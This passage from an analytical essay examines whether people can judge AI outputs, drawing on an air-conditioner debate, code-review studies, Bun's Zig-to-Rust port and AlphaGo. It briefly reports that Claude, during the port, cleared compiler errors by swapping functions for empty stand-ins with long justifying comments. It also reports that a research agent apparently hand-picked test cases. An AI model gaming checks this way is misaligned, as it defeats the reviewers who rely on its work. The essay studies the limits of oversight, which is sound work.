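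This drew the objection that people wouldn't notice the counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. But people would eventually discover some. For example, if two people disagree about whether a program has a security hole, one can try to break in. Researchers can also look for tricks that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to recognize, and see how the difficulty grows. They don't need to find one that is impossible to recognize.

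### Household goods and an air conditioner

Wentworth makes a broader argument from shopping in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He claims that if he researched one of the things in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, flip-flops, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them in the shop, so they didn't affect the sale, and the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the work people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

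He gives no survey to support this, and one commenter reported the opposite, saying that researching popular products mostly turns up clever features. But Wentworth and Christiano had argued about one product in detail two years earlier. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Wentworth complained about what was apparently Amazon's top-rated new air conditioner. It averaged 4.7 stars, and only 4 of its 104 reviews gave it one star.

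The air conditioner was a portable model with a single hose. This kind takes air from the room, uses it to carry off heat and blows it out of the window. Hot air from outside then leaks in to replace it. A second hose solves the problem by bringing in outdoor air to carry off the heat instead. Wentworth worried that buyers notice the cold air coming out of the front, but not the warm air seeping in elsewhere.

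Commenting on Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022), Christiano estimated the share of the cooling that a single-hose unit wastes as

$$\frac{T_{\text{outside}} - T_{\text{inside}}}{T_{\text{exhaust}} - T_{\text{inside}}}.$$

The exhaust air carries out heat in proportion to the bottom of the fraction, and the air that replaces it brings heat in, in proportion to the top. At 90°F outside, 80°F inside and 120°F in the exhaust, the waste is 10/40, or 25%. Christiano estimated 25–30% for those indoor and outdoor temperatures, so two hoses would cool the room 33–43% more. He thought the waste misled buyers by much less, perhaps 10%, because they mostly judge an air conditioner by how cool the room gets.

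Wentworth predicted an improvement of at least 50% and thought the margin would probably double. He then added a second hose made of cardboard to his own air conditioner and hung thermometers all over the room. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* gives these results:

| Cooling | One hose | Two hoses | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with outdoors, low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
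| Compared with outdoors, high fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Compared with the room when the unit was off, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

Wentworth had said in advance that he would compare the room's temperature with the temperature outdoors, and by that measure both men's predictions were wrong. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the unit off, so most of the difference had nothing to do with air conditioning. When he instead compared the room's temperature with the unit on and off, he found roughly the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this result because he chose the comparison after seeing the data.

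A hose costs about $20 and the air conditioner $300–500, so Wentworth concluded that buyers would choose the second hose if they understood the problem. His critics disagreed, because even with one hose the unit cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is colder than many people want, and shops sell two-hose models to anyone who prefers them. They thought buyers had chosen a cheap machine that did its job rather than overlooked a defect.

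A test of one machine in one room is very weak evidence about household goods in general, but it is better evidence of how hard judging can be. Two people who understood the physics argued about it at length, and neither predicted what the thermometers would show. Ordinary buyers know less, and the official efficiency rating doesn't help them much. According to *Preregistration*, the rating gives 80% of the weight to conditions in which it is only 3°F hotter outside than inside, when a single hose wastes little. In this case, producing was arguably easier than judging, since Wentworth built the improved version out of cardboard.

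That is unusual, though. Most shoppers who can't tell a good refrigerator from a mediocre one couldn't build either. Some of Wentworth's critics have pointed out that hidden flaws show only that judging is hard. To refute the claim that judging is easier than producing, he would have to show that buyers could make a better refrigerator more easily than they could find the flaws in the one in the shop.

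### When imperfect judging is good enough

Delegating work can be worthwhile even if the evaluator misses some errors. In the discussion of the halting example, Wentworth argued that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried the death penalty. The commenter who brought up the pile of sand replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if errors in them carried the same penalty.

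Both points matter, and a rough calculation shows how they fit together. Suppose a task takes $t$ hours to do and $c$ hours to check, and an error that nobody catches costs $L$ hours. Let $q$ be the chance that such an error remains if the evaluator delegates the task and checks the result, and $e$ the chance if she does it herself. Delegating saves time if

$$c + qL < t + eL, \quad \text{which means} \quad (q - e)L < t - c.$$

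Suppose a task takes ten hours to do and one to check, and an error remains 12% of the time if the evaluator delegates and 2% if she doesn't. Delegating is then worthwhile as long as an error is less bad than losing 90 hours. That is true for a newsletter but not for drug doses. If the AI system is good enough that $q$ is below $e$, delegating is worthwhile however bad an error would be, even if she is a poor judge. But she needs some idea of what $q$ is, and she can't learn it from her own checks, because $q$ measures the errors those checks miss.

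Wentworth thinks one gap in the checking is enough to rule out delegating to the most dangerous AI systems. If people's safety depends on a system not deceiving them and nobody can verify that it doesn't, verifying its other properties hardly helps. In the calculation, $L$ is then enormous and $q$ is unknown.

### What each side has established

Leike and the other defenders have made a good case that judging an output usually takes less work than producing it, at least when nothing selects outputs for fooling the evaluator. They have also shown that people can gain a lot from delegating when mistakes do little harm. Wentworth has shown that judging isn't always easier, and that a flaw can survive for years in a product its buyers like if they don't know where to look. He hasn't shown that most products have serious flaws of this kind, let alone most AI outputs.

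Neither side has established whether people can judge superhuman outputs accurately. Accuracy depends on the task and on who is judging, and the way to measure it is to compare people's verdicts with the truth where it is known.

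## Outputs too large or intricate to inspect

The "I'll know it when I see it" assumption holds only if defects show in what the evaluator examines. An inspector who recognizes every bad weld she looks at can still approve a bridge with bad welds, because she doesn't look at every weld. The assumption is plausible for a kitchen, which the owners can look over in ten minutes, but AI systems now produce outputs that nobody could look over in a year.

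### How defects stay out of sight

Some outputs take too long to check in full. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, points out that most people can reject a book summary that makes no sense, but checking a coherent one may mean reading the book. Reading a million lines of code at 400 lines an hour would take a full-time reader more than a year. Reading a random 5% would give her a fair idea of how common ordinary mistakes are, but if the program contains a single fatal mistake, she would have a 95% chance of missing it.

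A defect can also come from how parts interact, even when each part is sound on its own. Suppose the clinic's calendar stores appointments in local time, but the program that sends reminders expects universal time. The owner of a cat in Denver then gets the reminder for a 9 a.m. appointment at two or three in the morning. Someone who reads either part alone finds nothing wrong with it. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and some defects involve three or more parts.

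Other defects appear only on inputs that nobody tries in testing. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random trials have a 90% chance of missing the failure. If people then use the program a million times a day, it fails about 100 times a day. Trials by clients are probably less likely to catch such failures than random ones, since people trying out a booking form tend to type sensible names and dates. Brooks's prototypes also left out the exceptions.

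### What repeated trials leave behind

Suppose a system has 20 flaws, of which 15 can show up in trials and 5 cannot. Each round of trials finds and fixes 30% of the remaining visible flaws, so $15 \times 0.7^n$ visible flaws remain after $n$ rounds.

| Round | Flaws found in this round | Visible flaws left | Hidden flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 |

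The process converges on a system with no visible flaws, but that system may still have hidden ones. The numbers in the second column would be the same whether the system had no hidden flaws or 500, and so would the clinic manager's dwindling complaints.

Fixes can also introduce new hidden flaws. If one fix in ten does, the system has about 6.5 hidden flaws after ten rounds instead of 5. Such flaws could have contributed to the poor robustness of the prototyping teams' programs in the 1984 experiment, though simple neglect would also explain it.

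More rounds of the same trial don't help with the hidden flaws, but a different kind of examination might. If an automatic test can expose three of the five, those three start to disappear like the others. How much an evaluator can safely approve without reading it therefore depends on how many different ways she can examine it, and on whether they all miss the same flaws.

### Porting half a million lines in eleven days

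Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. He wanted fewer crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. The work took 11 days. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, which together wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished port added just over a million lines. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so he is not a neutral source.

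Nobody could have read all that code in 11 days, so Sumner relied on several substitutes. The most important was Bun's existing test suite, which on Linux has about 60,000 tests that make almost 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so they could run on both the old version and the new one. Sumner also checked that the tests were really running and that none had been skipped.

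Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to find reasons why it was wrong. In one change that compiled and looked plausible, a reviewer caught a defect in how individually sound parts worked together. The new code handed an object to an outside library, which would close it a moment later and then free its memory. But Rust automatically frees such an object as soon as the code has finished with it, so the library would have used memory that had already been freed and then freed it a second time.

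Sumner mostly supervised the process. He read a lot of the code side by side with the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences. When he found a recurring problem, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. At one point, Claude was removing compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem went away within hours.

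The whole test suite passed before he merged the new code on May 14. By July 8 he knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line, for instance, added a file to a list and checked that the addition had worked. Zig always runs the whole line, but Rust's compiler removes such checks from the finished product, and it removed the addition too. The developers' own debugging version still worked. Because the lines match, a reviewer comparing the two versions line by line will find this kind of defect especially hard to see.

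Other defects appeared only with unusual inputs. Bun crashed on text that started with a certain marker and had an odd number of bytes after it. A placeholder number that Claude had left in the code reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake in the Zig code. Comparing the two versions could not have revealed this mistake, because Claude had copied it into the new one.

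Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the new version since June 17, and according to Sumner "barely anyone noticed". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy, which supports the claim that the port is in wide use. Wide use with so few people noticing the change is good evidence that the port doesn't crash constantly, but weaker evidence about defects that users wouldn't notice. The 19 known problems are only those found within eight weeks.

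Even so, the port seems to have gone well, but it was unusually easy to check. For the time being, Sumner wanted the new version to work exactly like the old one, which Brooks thought nobody really wants. The old version therefore gave the right answer for almost any input, and anyone in doubt could run both and compare. The tests already existed, and years of earlier bugs had presumably shaped them. The evaluator had also written the original program. Someone who asks an AI system for an entirely new program has no reference version, and may have no tests except those the AI system writes.

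### When the volume of output outgrows the reviewers

Most companies still rely on code review to catch what tests miss. A developer submits a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to this practice at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

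The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

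The usual indicators barely moved. The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as the revert rate, fell slightly. This could mean that the company had been wasting its reviewers' time, and that review still catches what matters. But a revert happens only if a defect gets past review, someone later notices it, and that person decides to undo the change. Let $d$ be the share of submitted changes with a serious defect, $c$ the share of those that review catches, and $s$ the share of the rest that someone notices and reverts. Then

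$$\text{revert rate} = d\,(1-c)\,s.$$

Three invented cases give the same revert rate:

| Case | $d$ | $c$ | $s$ | Changes reverted | Defective changes that stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 60% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Review gets worse, and people notice less afterward | 10% | 20% | 25% | 2% | 6% |
| Review gets worse, but AI writes better code | 5% | 20% | 50% | 2% | 2% |

In the middle case the company has three times as many lasting defects as before, while in the bottom case nothing has changed for its customers. The revert rate is the same in both. It is plausible that $s$ would fall along with $c$, because people who haven't read a change are less likely to recognize the trouble it causes later.

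He and colleagues looked for other signs. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, which seems right. Reviewers had too much to read, but they weren't especially lax with AI's work, since the researchers found that AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author.

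Elsewhere there are signs that reviewers relax with AI's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes by AI agents, reports that the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned, correctly, that the agents were reliable. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, but size is a poor measure of risk. Many AI-written changes never reach a human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most of those in a large GitHub dataset got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place.

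Developers describe themselves as stricter than this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, 44% said they would typically block an AI-written change if they couldn't verify part of it in time, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Both findings could be true because they come from different people. A reviewer with twice as many changes may also stop noticing which parts she hasn't verified.

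### How many known bugs reviewers find

Researchers can test whether review catches defects by giving reviewers code with known bugs. Several recent studies test AI reviewers this way, which matters in its own right because companies now rely on them.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) takes bugs that people found and fixed in GitHub projects, traces each to the pull request that introduced it, and has an AI reviewer review that pull request. The reviewer succeeds if one of its top five comments identifies the bug. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those caught afterward. It did worse on bugs that can't be understood from one place in the code, as one would expect if the defect lies in how sound parts work together.

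The gap between the two figures matters for anyone who hopes that AI reviewers will catch what people miss. Suppose human reviewers catch 50 of 100 bugs. If the AI reviewer missed about 20% of the remaining 50, as it did with the bugs people had caught, 10 would get through. But it misses about 36% of the bugs that got past people, so 18 get through. The AI reviewer still helps a lot, but less than its headline score suggests, because it is more likely to miss the bugs that people also miss. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, so its catch rate on all the bugs people miss could be lower still.

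On another benchmark, the best systems found only about a third of the known defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which reports this result, advises against letting AI reviewers decide alone what to merge. The two benchmarks use different bugs and different counting rules, so the 80% and one-third figures are not directly comparable.

Detection also depends on whether the flaw can be seen in the code at all. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small functions with planted bugs, some of which were wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry. One function scheduled aircraft maintenance only after a plane had passed its limits on both hours and flight cycles, although passing either one should have been enough. The code looks sensible to a reader who doesn't know the rule. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the AI model. Each experiment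 used only five functions, so the exact rates mean little, but the spread suggests that a single detection rate for "code review" would be uninformative.

These figures don't necessarily apply to people, and the bugs didn't necessarily come from AI-written code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Some participants left no comments even on the buggy code, though they may have noticed bugs without reporting them. The researchers then began to require at least one comment per review. Participants also rated the same code more highly when it was labeled as written by a senior engineer, though the label gave no information about what the code does.

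Sometimes a reviewer finds the defect and approves the code anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a Claude Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches in one setting, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. Reviewers also rejected patches labeled correct, often for good reason. Of 27 such reviews in the study, 18 pointed to a real defect that was also in the project's official fix, which people had approved and which had passed the tests.

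### What structure, tests and use can add

Defenders of large AI outputs can reply that nobody reads all of a large human-written program either. People still rely on operating systems, because engineers have developed ways to find defects without reading all the code.

One of these is modular design, in which each part exchanges data with only a few others, through connections the developers defined in advance. If each of the 100 parts connects to only four others, there are 200 connections to check instead of 4,950 pairs. A strict programming language also helps. Rust's compiler rules out classes of memory errors for every possible input, except in sections the programmer has marked as unsafe. In Bun, those sections make up about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, so someone looking for memory errors knows where to start, and a small team could read them all.

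Tests can cover far more cases than a person could try. After the port, Sumner's team set up a program that continuously feeds machine-generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. It has run them 100 billion times, which has led to around 15 fixes. This works well for crashes, which are easy to detect automatically. A wrong result that looks normal usually gets through unless somebody has specified the right one. AI systems can also write tests, but according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, these catch fewer faults than human-written tests, even when they run without problems.

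More faults appear after long use. The last Zig version of Bun leaked about 3 megabytes of memory every time a program used it to bundle files. Nobody would notice this after one build, but after 2,000 builds the process was using 6.7 gigabytes. Users also bring inputs that no tester would have thought of, such as the projects with too many long file names.

These methods are the main reason software works as well as it does, and they make the premise that defects are visible much stronger than it would be if people could only read the code. But some defects escape all of them. A payroll program that underpays a few employees by two dollars a month won't crash, and the employees probably won't check the arithmetic. If the person who wrote the tests misunderstood the tax rules in the same way as the program's author, the program will pass despite the mistake. Security holes are even harder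 to notice, because ordinary users never type the strange input that triggers one, so a hole can go through years of heavy use without a complaint until an attacker looks for it.

Many large outputs also can't be run on a computer. A 400-page contract can contain two clauses that are each reasonable but contradict each other if one of the parties goes bankrupt. Lawyers can divide the contract into sections and work through hypothetical cases, but they can't run anything like 1.4 million automatic checks, and the parties may not discover the contradiction until the bankruptcy happens.

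## Outputs above the evaluator's expertise

An evaluator can see a defect and take it for good work, as the clinic manager did with drug doses that would have alarmed a vet. More demonstrations won't help her, because she doesn't know which doses are right. With a superhuman output, there may be nobody who knows enough to spot the defect.

### Qualities that use does not reveal

Economists classify goods by when buyers find out how good they are. A buyer can check the color of a coat before paying. She can judge canned tuna only by eating it, which makes it an experience good, a term Phillip Nelson introduced in 1970. Three years later, Michael Darby and Edi Karni described credence goods, whose quality the buyer doesn't learn even by using them. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, which leaves the same scar whether or not the organ was diseased. A laboratory could examine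 the organ, but the patient would have to pay extra and trust the laboratory's result.

A prototype lets the client use the product before buying it. The clinic manager can learn within two days of using the trial version whether booking an appointment takes too many clicks, but she may still not know after two months whether the doses are right, because many animals survive an overdose and some sick animals die on the correct dose. So Brooks's case for prototypes is strong for experience goods but weak for credence goods.

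Expert advice is often a credence good, meaning that the recipient can't easily judge its quality even after following it. Suppose an AI program recommends surgery for a limping dog, and the dog recovers. It might also have recovered with rest, so to judge the advice, the owner would need to know what would have happened without the operation.

Which category a quality falls into also depends on the buyer. The dose is a credence quality for the manager, but the vet can check it at a glance. Some qualities of superhuman outputs may be credence qualities for everyone, including experts in the field.

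### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Professionals can misjudge a credence quality even in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI.

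| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 with it, and the developers would have believed it took 80.

One likely reason the developers didn't notice the slowdown, despite using the tools for weeks, is that nobody did the same task twice. A developer who finished a task with AI in two hours could only guess how long it would have taken without it. Each did about 15 tasks of very different lengths, so a difference of 19% would have been hard to detect from memory. The researchers could detect it only by pooling all the tasks, and even then the plausible range ran from 2% to 39% slower. This explanation is still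 a guess. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the researchers, about the gap between perception and reality, and Rush said their work doesn't fully explain it.

The trial measured time. The developers may have judged the AI's code well, and their projects had strict reviewers, so the result is better evidence about credence qualities than about expert judgment in general.

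It is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but neither result rules out a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers these figures weak evidence and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. One developer avoided tasks that would take twenty hours alone but only two with AI.

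Evaluators need to see some of the work done without AI to know whether it helps, but less of that work exists as people rely more on AI.

Surveys that ask people to estimate their own gains from AI depend on people judging those gains accurately. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR leans toward thinking that this knowledge made them more realistic, though it may have made them too cautious. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. The researchers could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

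Measuring the outcome directly works better where it is possible. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task of speeding up a script that trains an AI model. Participants with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. That figure doesn't depend on anyone's impression, because anyone can time the script. But the pilot compared one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how participants would have done without either.

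### Where reliable expert judgment comes from

The dose looks wrong to the vet at once, without any calculation. Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds, wrote a joint paper in 2009 on when to trust intuitions like hers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the two conditions from that paper. The environment must be regular enough that there is something to learn, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn it.

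Judgments about doses meet both conditions fairly well. The same amount of an anesthetic has similar effects on similar dogs, and the vet finds out within minutes if she has given too much. Her opinion on whether a ten-year-old dog should have a hip operation is less reliable, since she rarely learns what would have happened otherwise. She may feel equally sure about both, but Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide here, because an expert who never hears about her mistakes has no reason to become less confident.

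Goldfarb and colleagues also review other research with similar findings. The psychologist James Shanteau found that experts do best on tasks they can break into parts, with verifiable standards and regular feedback, while Philip Tetlock found that expertise tends to fail in long-range political prediction. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that medical diagnosis and intelligence analysis may meet Shanteau's conditions. That seems too optimistic about intelligence analysis, because analysts often don't find out whether they were right. Most of the team works for Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from expert opinion, so they have an interest in experts being reliable.

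Nobody has practiced judging superhuman outputs, though they may well have regularities that evaluators could learn. A hospital administrator who has seen forty reorganizations knows what those human plans looked like and how they turned out. A plan better than all forty may differ from them in ways that used to signal trouble.

Her signs of quality can also mislead her in the other direction, into approving a bad plan. People usually need to understand a subject to use its terminology correctly and write a thoughtful list of limitations, but an AI model can do both for a plan that won't work. Signs that the administrator has relied on successfully for twenty years then no longer help her judge a plan, and she won't discover this until some of the plans she approved have failed.

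Written standards can make experts more consistent. In a test by Goldfarb and colleagues, two experts used the same rules to judge whether AI answers about the news were neutral. Their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The company's automated judge then matched the experts' consensus well. But that consensus was also the answer key, so if the experts shared a blind spot, the judge would have scored higher by sharing it too.

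### Outputs the evaluator cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the limit generally. It divides all the outputs an evaluator might see into groups, with two outputs in the same group exactly when she can't tell them apart. Her verdict depends only on what she perceives, so she has to give the same verdict on every output in a group.

Let $P(s)$ be what she perceives when she sees output $s$, and let $g$ be whatever rule she uses to turn perceptions into verdicts. Then

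$$P(s) = P(s') \quad \Longrightarrow \quad g(P(s)) = g(P(s')).$$

This is nearly a tautology, but it holds for every rule $g$, so the clinic manager can't avoid it by trying harder or caring more about being right. If a good treatment plan and a fatal one look the same to her, she will accept both or reject both. Even if she tosses a coin, she is no more likely to reject the fatal plan than the good one.

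It follows that there is a ceiling on her accuracy. If group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of all outputs, and a share $r_k$ of that group is right, then the best she can do is

$$\text{highest possible accuracy} = \sum_k w_k \max(r_k,\, 1 - r_k).$$

Suppose the manager has 100 treatment plans to judge. To her, 80 look ordinary and 20 look odd, and she can't distinguish them any further. 72 of the ordinary plans and 8 of the odd ones are right. Her best policy is to accept every ordinary plan and reject every odd one, which gives the correct verdict on 84 plans, with eight false acceptances and eight false rejections. A vet who notices that six of the ordinary-looking plans contain a wrong dose can judge 90 correctly. The manager can't match that by studying the plans for longer unless she learns to recognize the wrong doses.

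The manager may do much worse than the ceiling. She can tell the two plans apart, because anyone can see that 5 milligrams and 11 milligrams are different doses, but she may still not know which plan is right. Mahran makes a similar point, that drawing a distinction is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well.

The evaluator also can't discover which differences she is missing by looking at outputs one at a time, because two outputs she can't distinguish give her the same impression as one output seen twice. Comparing outputs side by side, as raters do in RLHF, can reveal some of these differences. A rater who would have passed each of two answers separately may notice, when she reads them together, that they contradict each other. She then knows that at least one is wrong, though not which.

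Adding evaluators raises the level of output a group can judge only if one of them can make a distinction that the others can't. By this argument, ten clinic managers with the same background are hardly better than one, but a manager and a vet together can be better than either alone.

In Mahran's model, the evaluator's perception is fixed, so someone who learns a new distinction counts as a different evaluator. That is fine for the mathematics, but whether people can learn such distinctions is an empirical question, and board games offer some evidence on it.

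### Rejecting a move because no human would play it

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals thought a stone gave the opponent too much territory at that stage. One of the English-language commentators, a professional of the highest rank, called it a very strange move, and the other thought it was a mistake. DeepMind estimated that a human player would have chosen it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became famous for its brilliance.

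The commentators might have wrongly rejected this move if they had been able to veto it. If they had been RLHF raters, their ratings would have trained the program to play more like a human professional, and so probably worse.

Evaluators should not assume that a strong program is right when it does something odd. In the fourth game, after a brilliant move by Lee, AlphaGo played a series of strange moves that were bad, and it lost. A spectator who could see only that a move was strange could not have told these moves from good ones like Move 37. If Move 37 had led that spectator to trust AlphaGo's strange moves, they would have misjudged game four.

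Go has a final score, so everyone could see who had won, and professionals could review the games knowing the result. Even this doesn't prove that move 37 itself was good, since a player can win despite a poor move.

### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

Experts can learn to recognize some of what they miss. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself. In 2023 Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts, meaning patterns associated with particular choices of move. They kept only concepts that human games didn't contain and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. They then tried to teach these concepts to four top grandmasters.

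The grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied what AlphaZero would have played there and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set. This is a demanding test because they had to find the moves themselves, not just approve them.

The study had four participants and no comparison group, so ordinary practice could explain part of the improvement. A more serious limitation is that the grandmasters had good reason to trust AlphaZero. It had beaten the best existing chess programs, so matching its choices was a sensible measure of learning. If nobody knows whether a system's legal strategies or hospital plans are good, experts could learn its errors from the same kind of lessons, as the clinic manager could from the booking program's screens.

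### Researchers who rejected AI's answers to their own questions

Experts do catch bad AI work, at least when it is worse than their own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions, but not the findings, of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, the AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors, who worked with the team on the study, then graded what the agent wrote as if reviewing for the conference.

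One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The second question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". A reader new to the subject might have taken that conclusion for an ordinary negative result. David Africa, the other reviewer, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its main test cases by hand, and that it hedged so heavily that he could hardly tell what it had done.

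Both reviewers were confident, with good reason, because they had spent months on the same questions. They also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. But their detailed criticisms, such as that some conclusions didn't follow from the experiments, don't depend on who wrote the papers.

The study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognized excellent work. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer who rejects everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the study's AI reviewers, and it applies equally to the human ones. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found. But it listed the fatal flaws next to minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

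In a 2025 experiment that Kirgis and colleagues mention, a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for blind review at a workshop, and less specialized reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance. That paper may have deserved its score, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may not be able to establish whether a finding is correct. They also point out that developers can submit many papers and report only the successes.

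One sensible response is to delegate only work that one is able to judge. An academic describes doing this in Future of Being Human's *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing*. Fable's papers on an unfamiliar problem were hard to read, and therefore hard to evaluate, so the academic asked for one that built on their own research. After nearly two days of feedback and checks of its claims and citations, the new paper was almost good enough to submit. That is encouraging, but people who follow this policy can't use AI where it would add the most, on questions beyond their own expertise.

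### Mistakes in the answer keys

Expert judgment looks worse in a setting where it should be at its best. Mathematicians wrote the problems and answers for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems, and other mathematicians reviewed them. In 2026 Epoch AI, the research organization that runs FrontierMath, published a correction addressing errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, also found errors. Some of these errors are probably harmless, such as an ambiguity that misleads nobody. Still, FrontierMath's writers chose their own questions and had no deadline like a conference reviewer's, yet they and their reviewers missed many mistakes.

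Mistakes in an answer key matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose a test has 100 problems, 10 of which have a wrong official answer. A system that can solve a third of all problems gets credit for 30 of the 90 whose official answers are right. It also solves about 3 of the other 10, but those answers don't match the key and are marked wrong. So about 3 of its 70 apparent failures are correct answers. A system that can solve 90% gets credit for 81 and has 19 apparent failures, of which about 9, or nearly half, are correct answers. An evaluator who assumes that the key is right will think the system has stopped improving just short of a perfect score.

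In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that only the hardest problems still distinguish the leading AI models, and that few people can write them. Their evidence is an economic model and data from a platform that hires experts, and it doesn't include error counts. But if few people can write these problems, few can check them either, so mistakes are likely to last longest in the problems most needed to compare models.

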